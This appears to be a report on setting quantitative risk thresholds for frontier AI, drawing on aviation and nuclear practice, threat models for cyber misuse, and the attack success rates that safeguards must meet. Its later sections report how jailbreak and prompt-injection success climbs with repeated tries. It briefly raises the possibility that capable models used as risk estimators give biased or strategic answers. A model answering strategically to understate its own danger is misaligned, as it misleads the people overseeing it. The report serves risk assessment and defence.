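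Industries usually operate at much lower risk than these limits allow. In 1999/2000 the death rate in British construction was 1 in 21,438, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers. According to HSE, even the most hazardous industries are normally well below that limit. The FAA similarly warns that its figures are not goals for the accident rate. An AI developer that treated such a limit as its target would be aiming for a level of risk far above what is usual in the original industry.

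### Why worse outcomes get lower limits

Aviation limits how often a failure may occur according to its severity. The limit is about once in 100,000 flight-hours for a failure that causes passengers distress and perhaps injuries, about once in 10 million for one that seriously injures or kills a small number of people, and about once in a billion for one that kills several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

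Part of the reason is arithmetic. If one accident would do ten times as much harm as another, it has to be ten times less likely for the expected harm to be the same. Some regulators go further because they regard one accident with 1,000 deaths as worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a Dutch nuclear limit, which allows an accident with $10 \times N$ deaths a yearly probability of:

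$$\frac{10^{-5}}{N^2}$$

| Deaths in one accident | Permitted probability per year | Expected deaths per year at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.000001 |

Each time the death toll grows tenfold, the permitted probability falls a hundredfold, so expected deaths fall tenfold. Under a rule like this, a developer could not offset a small chance of an enormous disaster by preventing an equal number of expected deaths from minor incidents.

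### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit stated directly in terms of the probability and severity of harm. In a template from Koessler and colleagues, the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. The capability thresholds that AI companies use stand in for risk because capabilities are easier to test.

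Koessler and colleagues want companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company would first state how much risk it accepts. It would then model the ways an AI system could cause harm and look for the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit without added safeguards. That level would become the capability threshold, and the company would rely mainly on it for day-to-day decisions.

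Stating the limit first makes it harder to adjust the limit to suit the result, and lets a company apply the same limit to different dangers. Without a common unit, a company might guard against one expected death from cyberattacks much more carefully than against one from biological weapons, and not notice. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and paid little attention to how likely that harm was. Ignoring likelihood can make thresholds too strict or too lax.

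Koessler and colleagues don't want decisions to be based on risk estimates alone, because the estimates are too unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, so most estimates depend on models and expert judgement. Companies know about capabilities and use, while governments hold intelligence about attackers, so neither has all the necessary information. A strict limit would also give companies another reason to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty would make this easy. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest that a company that crosses a risk threshold could be required to notify its board or regulator, or to run further tests. They would give the thresholds more weight as estimates improve.

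A limit that a company can override may do little to constrain it. Nuclear regulation partly addresses this problem by leaving the discretion to the regulator. The NRC describes the boundaries in its guide as "intentionally blurry" and its figures as indicative, because it also regards risk models as approximate. Its staff examine a case more closely as the result approaches a boundary. However, when a plant operator approves its own changes, it may not treat the guidelines as met if its figures exceed them, although it can submit more information and ask the NRC to decide. Most AI companies approve their own releases, so under this model they would need firmer limits than a company that had to convince a regulator.

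The nuclear guide also supports using substitute measures. Core damage and radioactive release are substitutes for the NRC's underlying public health goals. The NRC chose them with those goals in mind, whereas AI companies have mostly set capability thresholds without stating a corresponding risk limit.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. They could define these thresholds by capabilities, by risk estimates or in other ways, and companies have mostly chosen capabilities. A limit stated only in words, such as Anthropic's "low", would technically be a risk threshold, but Koessler and colleagues found that such limits appear to be very uncommon in regulation.

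At the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD's AI unit held a workshop on these problems with developers, including Google DeepMind and Meta, and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. The OECD's account of it, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reports doubts about whether limits like aviation's could work for AI, since the systems keep changing, have many uses and offer little data on past incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. This reply is partly right, because a new industry can state how much harm it would tolerate before it knows how to measure its risk. But it can't show that it has kept within that limit until it can measure the risk.

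### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires that the risk remaining after safeguards be judged acceptable for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as some of those used in hiring. For the most capable general-purpose models, it calls for measures proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks. The Act does not set a numerical limit in either case.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a procedure for the second duty. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign must define measurable risk tiers for each major type of risk. The tiers must be based on what a model can do, and may also include estimates of the risk itself. Companies must also explain how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable, include a safety margin, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable.

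California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing the thresholds they use to assess whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a "foreseeable and material" risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. It sets no numerical probability, so a developer could comply without stating how likely such an incident is.

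### Who should decide

Both sets of rules leave the figure largely to companies. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators would have more legitimacy and better incentives, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. They still want companies to define thresholds if regulators don't, since companies already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, whether or not they state it.

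Britain set its nuclear risk limits through public debate. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the long inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. He wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk", and wanted a document that the public, experts and Parliament could respond to. ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, says its current accident targets came from public inquiries and government policy, and does not treat them as legal limits.

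The case for letting developers decide is that they know their models best, which helps them estimate a risk but gives them no special insight into how much of it others should bear. Participants in the OECD workshop made the related point that a threshold's dependence on value judgements can be hard to see when it is expressed in numbers. A national regulator, however, would be setting a limit for many people it does not represent, because people anywhere in the world can use a large AI service or suffer from its misuse.

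### Added risk or total risk

When AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to measure the risk it adds, in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill far more people.

It is hard to choose a baseline for measuring the risk a new model adds. A developer could compare the model with a world without AI, its competitors' models, or its own previous model. The last two comparisons make the added risk look smaller when existing models are already dangerous. If developers also include models they expect competitors to release, each can justify being reckless by predicting that the others will be.

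The NRC limits both the risk that a change adds and the plant's total risk. If a change adds less than one in a million per year to the probability of core damage, the NRC will consider it without requiring a calculation of the total. If the change adds between one in a million and one in 100,000, the operator must also show that the total is below one in 10,000. Above one in 100,000, the NRC would not normally consider the change. If a plant proposed twenty changes that each added nine in a million, each would be small enough on its own, but together they would add 1.8 in 10,000, so the limit on the total would prevent the plant from making all twenty.

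AI companies face the same problem when they judge a new model against an earlier one, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 5.

### Expected harm and irreversible catastrophe

Expected harm makes different dangers comparable. It works well for frequent, limited losses such as card fraud, where a company can observe the average, compensate the victims and correct its mistakes. Nobody can do this after a catastrophe that ends or permanently damages a society.

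HSE believes that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are. Applied strictly, this view would rule out almost any powerful technology, because nobody can show that the probability of disaster is zero. But HSE also recognises that rules designed for worst cases can overestimate risks and impose disproportionate costs. Koessler and colleagues take a middle position, with a larger safety margin for harms that are more serious or harder to reverse.

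The aviation approach seems the most practical for AI. A regulator could set a separate probability limit for each level of severity, and make the limits fall faster than the harm grows. Developers could still use expected harm to compare risks at the same severity level, but they could not use a reduction in fraud to justify a greater chance of catastrophe.

### Dividing a risk budget

A limit for society as a whole does not show how much risk any one company may create. In an invented example, society decides to tolerate 0.01 added events of a given severity per year, or one per century on average. The increase is relative to a world without any of the developers' systems, so none of them can use the others as an excuse. There are five developers, and two pathways by which someone could misuse a model to cause such an event. An even split gives each developer this much for each pathway:

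$$\frac{0.01}{5 \times 2} = 0.001 \text{ events per year}$$

Each share is one event per thousand years on average, far too rare for a developer to check by waiting to see what happens.

Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit came from a similar division. In the 1960s, as FAA recounts, British officials working on the Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight-hours. They attributed roughly 10% of these to aircraft systems, which suggested a limit of one in 10 million for all systems together. Checking whether every hazard combined stayed below this was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

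$$\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} \div 100 = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

The figure of 100 was an assumption that made the work manageable. The FAA has kept the resulting limit because safety in service has been acceptable. But it does not accept a design that meets the limit if a single failure could cause a catastrophe, and it does not consider a calculation that meets the limit sufficient if experience shows that the failure can happen.

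The AI example is based on less experience, so its assumptions matter more. An even split assumes that the list of developers and pathways is complete. If a sixth developer entered and also received 0.001 for each pathway, the total would rise to 0.012. To keep it at 0.01, every share would have to fall to about 0.00083. An undiscovered third pathway would also push the total risk over the budget, so society could hold some of the budget in reserve.

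Equal shares also ignore how many users each developer has. A developer with 60% of all users gets the same allowance as one with 2%, so it has to make each use of its system much safer. This may be reasonable, since the larger company can probably spend more on safety, but it favours small developers. Dividing the budget in proportion to users would remove that advantage but would reward companies for growing.

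One pathway may also cost more to make safer than the other. US space regulators once limited the risk from each of three rocket launch dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast) to 30 in a million. They later replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which Koessler and colleagues note is about the same overall. In the AI example, a developer with a combined allowance of 0.002 could accept 0.0015 on the pathway that was harder to secure and keep the other to 0.0005.

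The shares can be added up even if the risks are not independent, because expected numbers of events always add up. But links between the risks affect how the events are spread over time. If one jailbreak worked on all five developers' models, several events could happen in the same year after centuries without any. The average would still be 0.01 events per year, but a society especially averse to large disasters might want a smaller budget.

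## Tracing a metric to expected harm with a threat model

A developer must estimate risk from what it can measure to know whether it is within its risk budget, and test scores are the most plentiful measurements. Converting a score into a risk estimate also requires information that the test doesn't provide, starting with how often people make the requests in the test and what happens after the model complies.

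### Weighting failures by how common the requests are

The simplest conversion needs only one additional figure. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real queries that contain such a request:

$$\text{exposure-weighted failure} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

They applied this to Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model. The refusal rates came from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the prevalence came from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with chatbots.

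| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Failure rate | Share of real queries | Failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 4.9% | 0.14% | 69 |

The refusal rates for hate and self-harm are less than three percentage points apart, but the model would produce about six times as many failures on hate, because its failure rate there is a little over twice as high and the requests are nearly three times as common. Self-harm could still be the larger risk, because the calculation leaves out severity and one bad answer about self-harm could lead to a death.

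Yu and colleagues warn that WildChat has sampling bias. The bias matters most for serious misuse, since people planning a crime would presumably avoid a chatbot whose logs researchers can read.

The number of users can affect expected harm more than benchmark scores do. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark of mental-health conversations with American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each fell below the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time. After weighting the results by severity, by how far the responses fell short, and by estimated use, Yu and colleagues estimated that the potential harm from the OpenAI model was about 14 times that from the Anthropic model.

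The OpenAI model had an estimated 46,200 conversations a month and the Anthropic model 2,300, which more than accounts for this difference. The harm score per conversation is higher for the Anthropic model, at about 0.52 compared with 0.34 for the OpenAI model. A health authority deciding where to intervene first would want the total, but a parent choosing a chatbot would want the score per conversation.

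### From a jailbreak to a lawsuit

Yu and colleagues also work through a longer chain to estimate how much a medium-sized chatbot platform might pay each year because users trick the model into infringing copyright.

| Factor | Estimate | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the platform | 3.6 million | 3.6 million queries |
| Share that attempt a jailbreak | 1% | 36,000 attempts |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 0.6% | 216 infringements |
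| Share of infringements that lead to a lawsuit | 0.2% | 0.43 lawsuits |
| Damages per lawsuit | $31,591 | About $14,000 |

Yu and colleagues rounded the factors before multiplying, so they reported a liability of about $10,000. The only safety metric among the factors is the 0.6%, which is the success rate of known jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo on the copyright items in HarmBench. For the number of queries, they assumed 1,000 daily users who each send about ten. For the share of infringements that reach court, they divided the 3,944 copyright cases filed in US federal courts each year by roughly 2 million takedown notices.

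The 1% covers WildChat queries that look like any kind of jailbreak, because no reliable figure exists for copyright jailbreaks alone. If one jailbreak in twenty concerned copyright, the estimate would fall to about $700. But some users would get infringing text simply by asking for it, which would raise the estimate. The lawsuit figure is also doubtful, because takedown notices mostly concern publicly posted material and a copyright owner may never see a chatbot's private answer.

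The damages figure, by contrast, probably makes the estimate too low. Yu and colleagues averaged 202 awards from 2011 to 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which gives a typical award. Expected loss requires the ordinary average, which counts rare, enormous awards in full. The awards vary so much that one two standard deviations above the typical award on that scale is $2.9 million. If they follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for such data, the ordinary average would be about 13 times the typical award, and the yearly liability would be about $175,000.

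Yu and colleagues offer the calculation as an illustration and encourage others to substitute their own values. Anyone doing so should also decide whose loss to count. The 99.8% of infringements that never reach court cost the platform nothing but may still harm the copyright owner. Anyone setting a limit on harm to others would therefore have to put a value on all 216 infringements.

### Six steps from a scenario to a yearly loss

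One successful request can infringe copyright, but a cyberattack takes many steps, and an AI model may help with only some of them. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, set out a six-step method for estimating such risks. They developed it on cyberattacks and also intend it for weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but not for diffuse effects such as job losses.

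The first step is to choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a method of attack. Existing lists of attackers, targets and methods give 560 combinations, far too many to model. Murray and colleagues keep those that resemble past attacks or that AI would make easier, and discard implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence targets.

Next, they break each scenario into four factors:

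$$\text{expected yearly loss} = A \times T \times P \times D$$

This resembles the formula of Anterola and colleagues, but it splits the yearly number of attempts into the number of attackers, $A$, and the attempts per attacker, $T$, because AI could attract new attackers or let existing ones work faster. $D$ is the damage per success. $P$, the probability of success, is the product of the probabilities of the necessary steps, each estimated assuming the earlier steps succeeded.

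How finely to divide an attack into steps is a matter of judgement. Narrow steps are easier to match to a benchmark, and they show where AI helps most. But experts who estimate the steps separately may each imagine a different attack, and a list of specific routes will miss some that attackers would find.

The third step is to estimate the baseline, meaning the risk without AI, from past attack rates, incident reports and expert review. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three.

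Murray and colleagues then choose key risk indicators, which are measurements of an AI system that give indirect evidence about the factors. Trials with human participants would be more informative than benchmarks, but they are expensive and their results soon go out of date, whereas anyone can run a benchmark cheaply on each new model. They look for benchmarks that are relevant to the attack, accepted by other researchers, and not already mastered by current models, and they rank the tasks in each by difficulty.

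The fifth step connects benchmark scores to risk. Experts imagine a model that can solve a particular task more than nine times out of ten, but no harder task that reliably. They then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to develop a certain type of malware. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the researchers fill in the values between them. For each estimate, the experts give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. The researchers can then estimate a new model's risk just by running the benchmark on it.

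Finally, a computer draws a value for every factor from the experts' ranges, calculates the yearly loss, and repeats this many times. This technique, Monte Carlo simulation, gives a range of losses instead of a single figure. A developer could use it to estimate the probability that losses will exceed a certain amount in a year, and compare that probability with a risk threshold.

Because the factors multiply, modest increases in several of them can greatly increase the expected loss. In a hypothetical attack with four steps that each succeed half the time, 6.25% of attempts succeed. If AI raised the success rate of each step to 60%, about 13% of attempts would succeed. If it also raised the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker by half each, the expected loss would be 4.7 times as high.

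### Nine cyberattack scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, which range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states and include ransomware and sabotage of infrastructure. It divides the attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or stealing credentials.

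They used two of about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, with difficulty measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Neither tests the ability to deceive people, so even the estimates for phishing depend on scores for technical tasks.

Murray and colleagues estimated the risk at two levels of capability. The first was the best performance available in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench and an OpenAI coding agent solved 12.5% of BountyBench. The second was "saturation", where a hypothetical AI reliably solves every task in both benchmarks. Models have improved so much since then that the saturation estimates probably fit current models better.

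Murray and colleagues collected human estimates through a Delphi study, in which experts make separate estimates, discuss them, and then revise them. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they invited took part. The study covered only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, because that scenario alone required each expert to make 50 estimates per round. For the other scenarios, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity specialists, and a human expert checked its estimates for implausible values.

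With the best AI of October 2025, the estimated risk was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most for amateur phishing. With an AI that saturates the benchmark, the estimates were significantly higher still. None of the four factors explained the increase in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor. In some scenarios, the increase depended on a bottleneck. According to the language-model estimates for attacks on large infrastructure, for example, current AI could not help much with sophisticated exploits, but an AI able to saturate the benchmark probably could. A benchmark score might therefore rise for some time with little effect on risk, and then a further small rise might increase risk a great deal.

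The estimated risk fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The language-model estimators reasoned that AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they used a distribution with this mean:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{\text{lowest} + 4 \times \text{most likely} + \text{highest}}{6}$$

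In an invented example, the most likely number of attackers is 10 and the range is 1 to 100, which gives a mean of 23.5. If an estimator keeps the 10 but narrows the range to 5 to 20, the mean drops to 10.8. The language models often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, so the expected loss could fall even if none of the most likely values did.

In the small-company ransomware scenario, the human and language-model estimates of probabilities were within 6% of each other on average, but the language models' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. After multiplication, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language models' estimate. A few very high values also pulled the humans' mean above the middle half of their own distribution. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, which is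 sensible because a factor of ten could turn a comfortable pass into a clear failure.

The estimates assume that attackers have full access to a model's dangerous abilities, either by defeating its safeguards or by using a model with downloadable weights. A developer with strong safeguards would need to add a factor for how often those safeguards work.

### Thresholds from a Bayesian network

A few companies have put numbers into their cyber thresholds. The coding start-up Magic included a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework suggested that a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled productivity on key cyber tasks, but the company later dropped this figure. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed these and other thresholds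 and found that they were generally binary and contained no probabilities.

In the paper, Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using Bayesian networks instead. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, called nodes, joined by arrows. Each node has several possible states, each with a probability, and an arrow means that the state of one node affects the probabilities of another.

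To build a threat model, researchers start with a threshold stated in words and break it into factors they can estimate. In the Berkeley example, AI crosses the threshold if it changes attackers' methods so much that defences cannot keep up, or if it rapidly or dramatically changes the threat landscape. The network's phishing branch includes nodes for how credible the messages are, how well the AI writes, who the attackers are, how many attacks defenders detect, and how quickly defenders adapt.

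Evidence for these nodes can come from benchmarks, crime statistics, experiments and experts. In one experiment Jackson and colleagues cite, an automated AI system persuaded 54% of its targets to click a link, about the same as human experts and far above the 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same research, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages without a false alarm. Looking only at the first result would lead someone to overestimate the danger, at least for targets with such a detector.

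Researchers can combine expert opinion with data by treating the opinion as imaginary observations. Suppose experts think that 30% of attacks of a certain kind succeed, and the researchers count this view as 20 observed attacks, 6 of them successful. If 25 of the next 50 real attacks succeed, the new estimate is 31 out of 70, or 44%. Giving the experts' view more weight would keep the estimate closer to 30%.

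The network also allows reasoning from effects to causes. In another invented example, researchers think there is a 20% chance that AI has crossed the threshold. They would expect a sharp rise in reported losses with a probability of 60% if it had, and 15% if it hadn't. If losses then rise sharply, the probability that AI has crossed the threshold becomes:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.15} = 0.5$$

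The last node could have the states "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable", and the network would give a probability for each. Society would still have to decide what "intolerable" means, and someone would have to choose the probability at which to act. A company that paused at a 50% chance of intolerable risk would be far more permissive than one that paused at 1%, even if both used the same network.

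### What each method can decide

SaferAI's method also arranges its factors in a Bayesian network. The two methods differ mainly in scope and result.

| | SaferAI | Berkeley |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One type of attack, step by step | The conditions that determine whether AI crosses a threshold, including defences |
| Main data | Past attacks and losses, benchmark scores, expert estimates at several levels of capability | Tests, incidents, threat intelligence and expert estimates for every node |
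| Result | Range of yearly losses in dollars | Probability of each level of risk |
| Typical use | Comparing losses with a limit, finding the steps where AI helps most | Monitoring how close a threshold is, testing how new evidence or defences would change the result |

A detailed Berkeley network would need a lot of data. If a node depended on three others with four states each, researchers would have to estimate its probabilities for 64 combinations. SaferAI limits this work by treating each step as a success or failure, but experts may still need up to a month of part-time work for one scenario. A standard Bayesian network also cannot contain loops, so it is poorly suited to modeling attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

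SaferAI's approach is useful for setting a required value because it produces an amount of harm. A developer could plot expected loss against the hardest benchmark task a model can solve, and set the required value at the point where the loss reaches its limit. But the limit for a scenario has to be the right share of the overall threshold. Murray and colleagues suggest working out how the scenario relates to the wider category of danger it represents, and scaling the threshold accordingly.

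However, any list of scenarios is incomplete, so the sum of their risks is probably too low. In their report on the workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds. If the total risk from nine scenarios exceeds the limit, the system is too risky, but if the total is below the limit, scenarios the researchers left out could still push it over. A lower bound can be good enough for choosing between countermeasures, but a claim that a system is safe enough requires an upper bound.

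### Checking the link between scores and probabilities

The weakest part of both methods is the link between a test result and a real-world probability. Researchers can compare a baseline with records of past attacks, but they have few records of what criminals achieve with a model of a given ability, and none for models that don't exist yet. The experiment with falsified probabilities was encouraging, but it tested the reviewer on baselines, where he had experience.

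The Delphi study gives some reason for concern about the mapping. One expert gave the same estimate for every task linked to a factor, as if a more capable model made no difference. Another put a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as a person aware of the disagreement might. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. The language models sometimes predicted less risk from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though they were told it could also solve all the easier ones.

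The language-model estimators did better on a test of consistency. When Murray and colleagues gave them scores on two benchmarks that measure similar abilities, the resulting estimates of uplift were within 3.6 percentage points of each other, though consistent estimates can still be wrong. The workshop report also points out that using language models to judge the danger of language models is circular, and that more capable models might give biased or strategic answers.

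Errors in the mapping compound, as uplift does. If someone's estimates for ten factors are each 30% too high, their product is almost 14 times the correct value. Random errors would partly cancel out, but a person who overestimates AI is likely to do so at every step. SaferAI allows for this by taking all the factors in each draw from the same expert, so the final range reflects the estimates of consistent optimists and pessimists.

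Researchers may be able to check a threat model against real losses. If the model predicts that AI will increase the damage from some crime tenfold, and yearly statistics show no change, part of the model is probably wrong. This could work for common crimes such as phishing, although the workshop participants noted that damage figures vary widely between sources and that incident reports rarely record whether AI played a part. As more attackers use AI, researchers will also find it harder to observe what attackers do without it. The check is useless for catastrophes, because the estimate is meant to help prevent the losses that would be needed to confirm it.

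A more practical option is to test one link at a time. The workshop report suggests comparing the estimates with the results of uplift studies, such as trials in which novice hackers attempt a challenge with unrestricted access to a model. If experts predicted that the model would double the novices' success rate but the rate rose by only a tenth, researchers would find the error without waiting for an attack. Volunteers may be less skilled or less determined than real criminals, so a good match would only partly confirm the estimates.

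### Unresolved problems and the case for explicit numbers

The workshop participants did not agree on how to structure a risk model. Adding detail can make it more realistic, but a model with ten factors has 45 pairs of factors that might depend on each other, and researchers would need evidence about each pair. When data are poor, a simpler model may be more reliable. Most current models also hold the attack and defence fixed, although both change from month to month.

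One partial solution is to build several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. If the results were similar, decision-makers could be more confident in them, although models based on the same experts' judgments could share the same mistakes. Two models might give different estimates of yearly damage but rank three countermeasures in the same order, which would be enough to decide where to spend money but not whether a system had stayed within a limit.

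Roel Dobbe, whom Yu and colleagues discuss, argues that this kind of calculation may be unsuitable for AI because failures arise from complex interactions between people and technology, not from parts that break at random. Yu and colleagues reply that failures in nuclear power and aviation also arise this way, and that engineers in those fields treat such estimates as approximate and combine them with safety factors and other kinds of analysis. The comparison is limited because those industries have decades of operating records, which AI developers lack.

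A better reply is that people can criticise and correct an explicit estimate. Murray and colleagues published their figures partly so that experts could identify where they disagree. Because they gave the ranges and reasoning behind their espionage result, for example, readers can see that part of the apparent fall in risk may be a product of the method. This possible error would have been much harder to find if a company had simply rated the risk "low".

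Whether mistakes get corrected depends on who can see the numbers and whether those people have a reason to check them. Some workshop participants thought that developers should produce the basic risk models and outside evaluators should challenge them, but that no organisation should both advise a developer and audit it. Jackson and colleagues also report support for sharing general findings widely but giving detailed attack scenarios only to trusted technical bodies. Participants suggested legal protection for developers that disclose a danger before they can prevent it, because they may otherwise have strong reasons to keep quiet.

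## Calculating the attack success rate a deployment can tolerate

Developers normally use a threat model to estimate harm from a test score. A developer that has already chosen a limit on harm can reverse the steps to find the score it needs. The arithmetic is short, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the inputs.

In this invented example, an AI assistant could help people carry out one kind of serious attack. Each year 50 people make a serious attempt. An attempt has a 2% chance of success with unrestricted help from the assistant and a 0.2% chance without AI. The developer's limit is 0.001 added events per year, which is its share of the risk budget for this pathway. That budget covers events of a given severity, so the limit already accounts for the damage per event.

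Without safeguards, the assistant would add this many events per year:

$$50 \times (0.02 - 0.002) = 0.9$$

Safeguards lower this figure by stopping some campaigns, where a campaign means all the tries that one attacker makes towards one goal. Suppose that an attacker who gets past the safeguards receives unrestricted help, and that everyone else is no better off than without AI. The share of campaigns that can get through is then:

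$$\frac{0.001}{0.9} \approx 0.0011 = 0.11\%$$

This is one campaign in 900. But most tests measure single tries, so the developer has to convert the figure. Suppose that each attacker tries 100 times and needs only one success, and that every try succeeds with the same probability $s$, whatever happened on the others. All 100 tries then fail with probability $(1-s)^{100}$, which gives:

$$1 - (1 - s)^{100} = 0.0011 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s \approx 0.000011 = 0.0011\%$$

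The required ASR is therefore about 0.0011%, or one success in 90,000 tries. At an ASR of 1%, which might look good in a system card, 63% of these campaigns would succeed. The assistant would add 0.57 events per year, 570 times the limit. A developer that mistook the 1% for a rate per campaign would expect only 0.009 events per year and underestimate the risk by a factor of 63.

### Which inputs matter most

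The table shows how the required ASR changes if one input is ten times lower or higher and the others stay the same.

| Input (invented) | Value in the example | Required ASR if ten times lower | Required ASR if ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 50 | 0.011% | 0.00011% |
| Success with unrestricted AI help | 2% | Any | 0.00010% |
| Success without AI | 0.2% | 0.0010% | Any |
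| Tries per campaign | 100 | 0.011% | 0.00011% |
| Limit on added events per year | 0.001 | 0.00011% | 0.011% |

The success rate without AI hardly matters as long as it is well below the rate with AI. Even if nobody could succeed without AI, the required ASR would fall only from 0.0011% to 0.0010%. Other sources of the same information substantially change the required ASR only if they are nearly as useful to attackers as the assistant. A developer who argues that its assistant is harmless because such sources exist would therefore need to show that they are this useful.

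The success rate with AI matters more, and it tends to rise as models improve. If a new model raised it from 2% to 20%, the safeguards would have to let through about one eleventh as many attempts to keep the risk the same. A developer that kept the same pass mark would be accepting about eleven times the risk.

The number of attempts and the number of tries are probably the hardest inputs to estimate. If each estimate could be ten times too high or too low, the required ASR could be anywhere from 0.11% to 0.000011%, a 10,000-fold range. The developer at least partly controls the number of tries. Banning attackers after 10 tries instead of 100 would help as much as a tenfold cut in ASR, provided they couldn't open new accounts.

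The example also assumes that one success is enough for the attacker. If an attacker needed two successful answers out of the 100 tries, the required ASR would be about 0.048%, more than forty times the limit for one success. How much help a campaign needs can't be determined from the test score, so someone who knows how attackers would use the model has to decide.

### Repeated tries in practice

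Real tests give some idea of how inaccurate it is to assume that tries are independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how often strong attacks succeeded on a Gray Swan benchmark. The last column shows the rate the formula predicts from the single-try result.

| Tries | Measured success rate | Prediction if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|
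| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical interface. Without safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first try and 78.6% by the 200th. If the tries were independent, the rate by the 200th would be almost exactly 100%. With safeguards, it was 57.1% after 200 tries. These attacks were prompt injections, so the figures may not apply to people asking for dangerous help.

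The gap probably exists because some targets are much harder than others. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examined repeated tries at mathematical problems and at jailbreaks. For any single problem or prompt, the chance that every try would fail shrank exponentially, matching the formula for independent tries. The average of that chance over all problems or prompts shrank much more slowly, following a power law, because a single try almost never succeeded on some of them.

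Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a method of prediction. They give each harmful request its own probability of success and assume that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For a large number of tries $N$, the share of requests that succeed at least once is approximately:

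$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\, N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. In practice, the share of requests still unbroken is multiplied by the same factor with each tenfold increase in tries. In the Opus 4.5 results, this share fell from 66.4% after 10 tries to 37% after 100. Another drop by the same factor would leave about 21% unbroken after 1,000 tries, so attacks would have succeeded on about 79% of requests.

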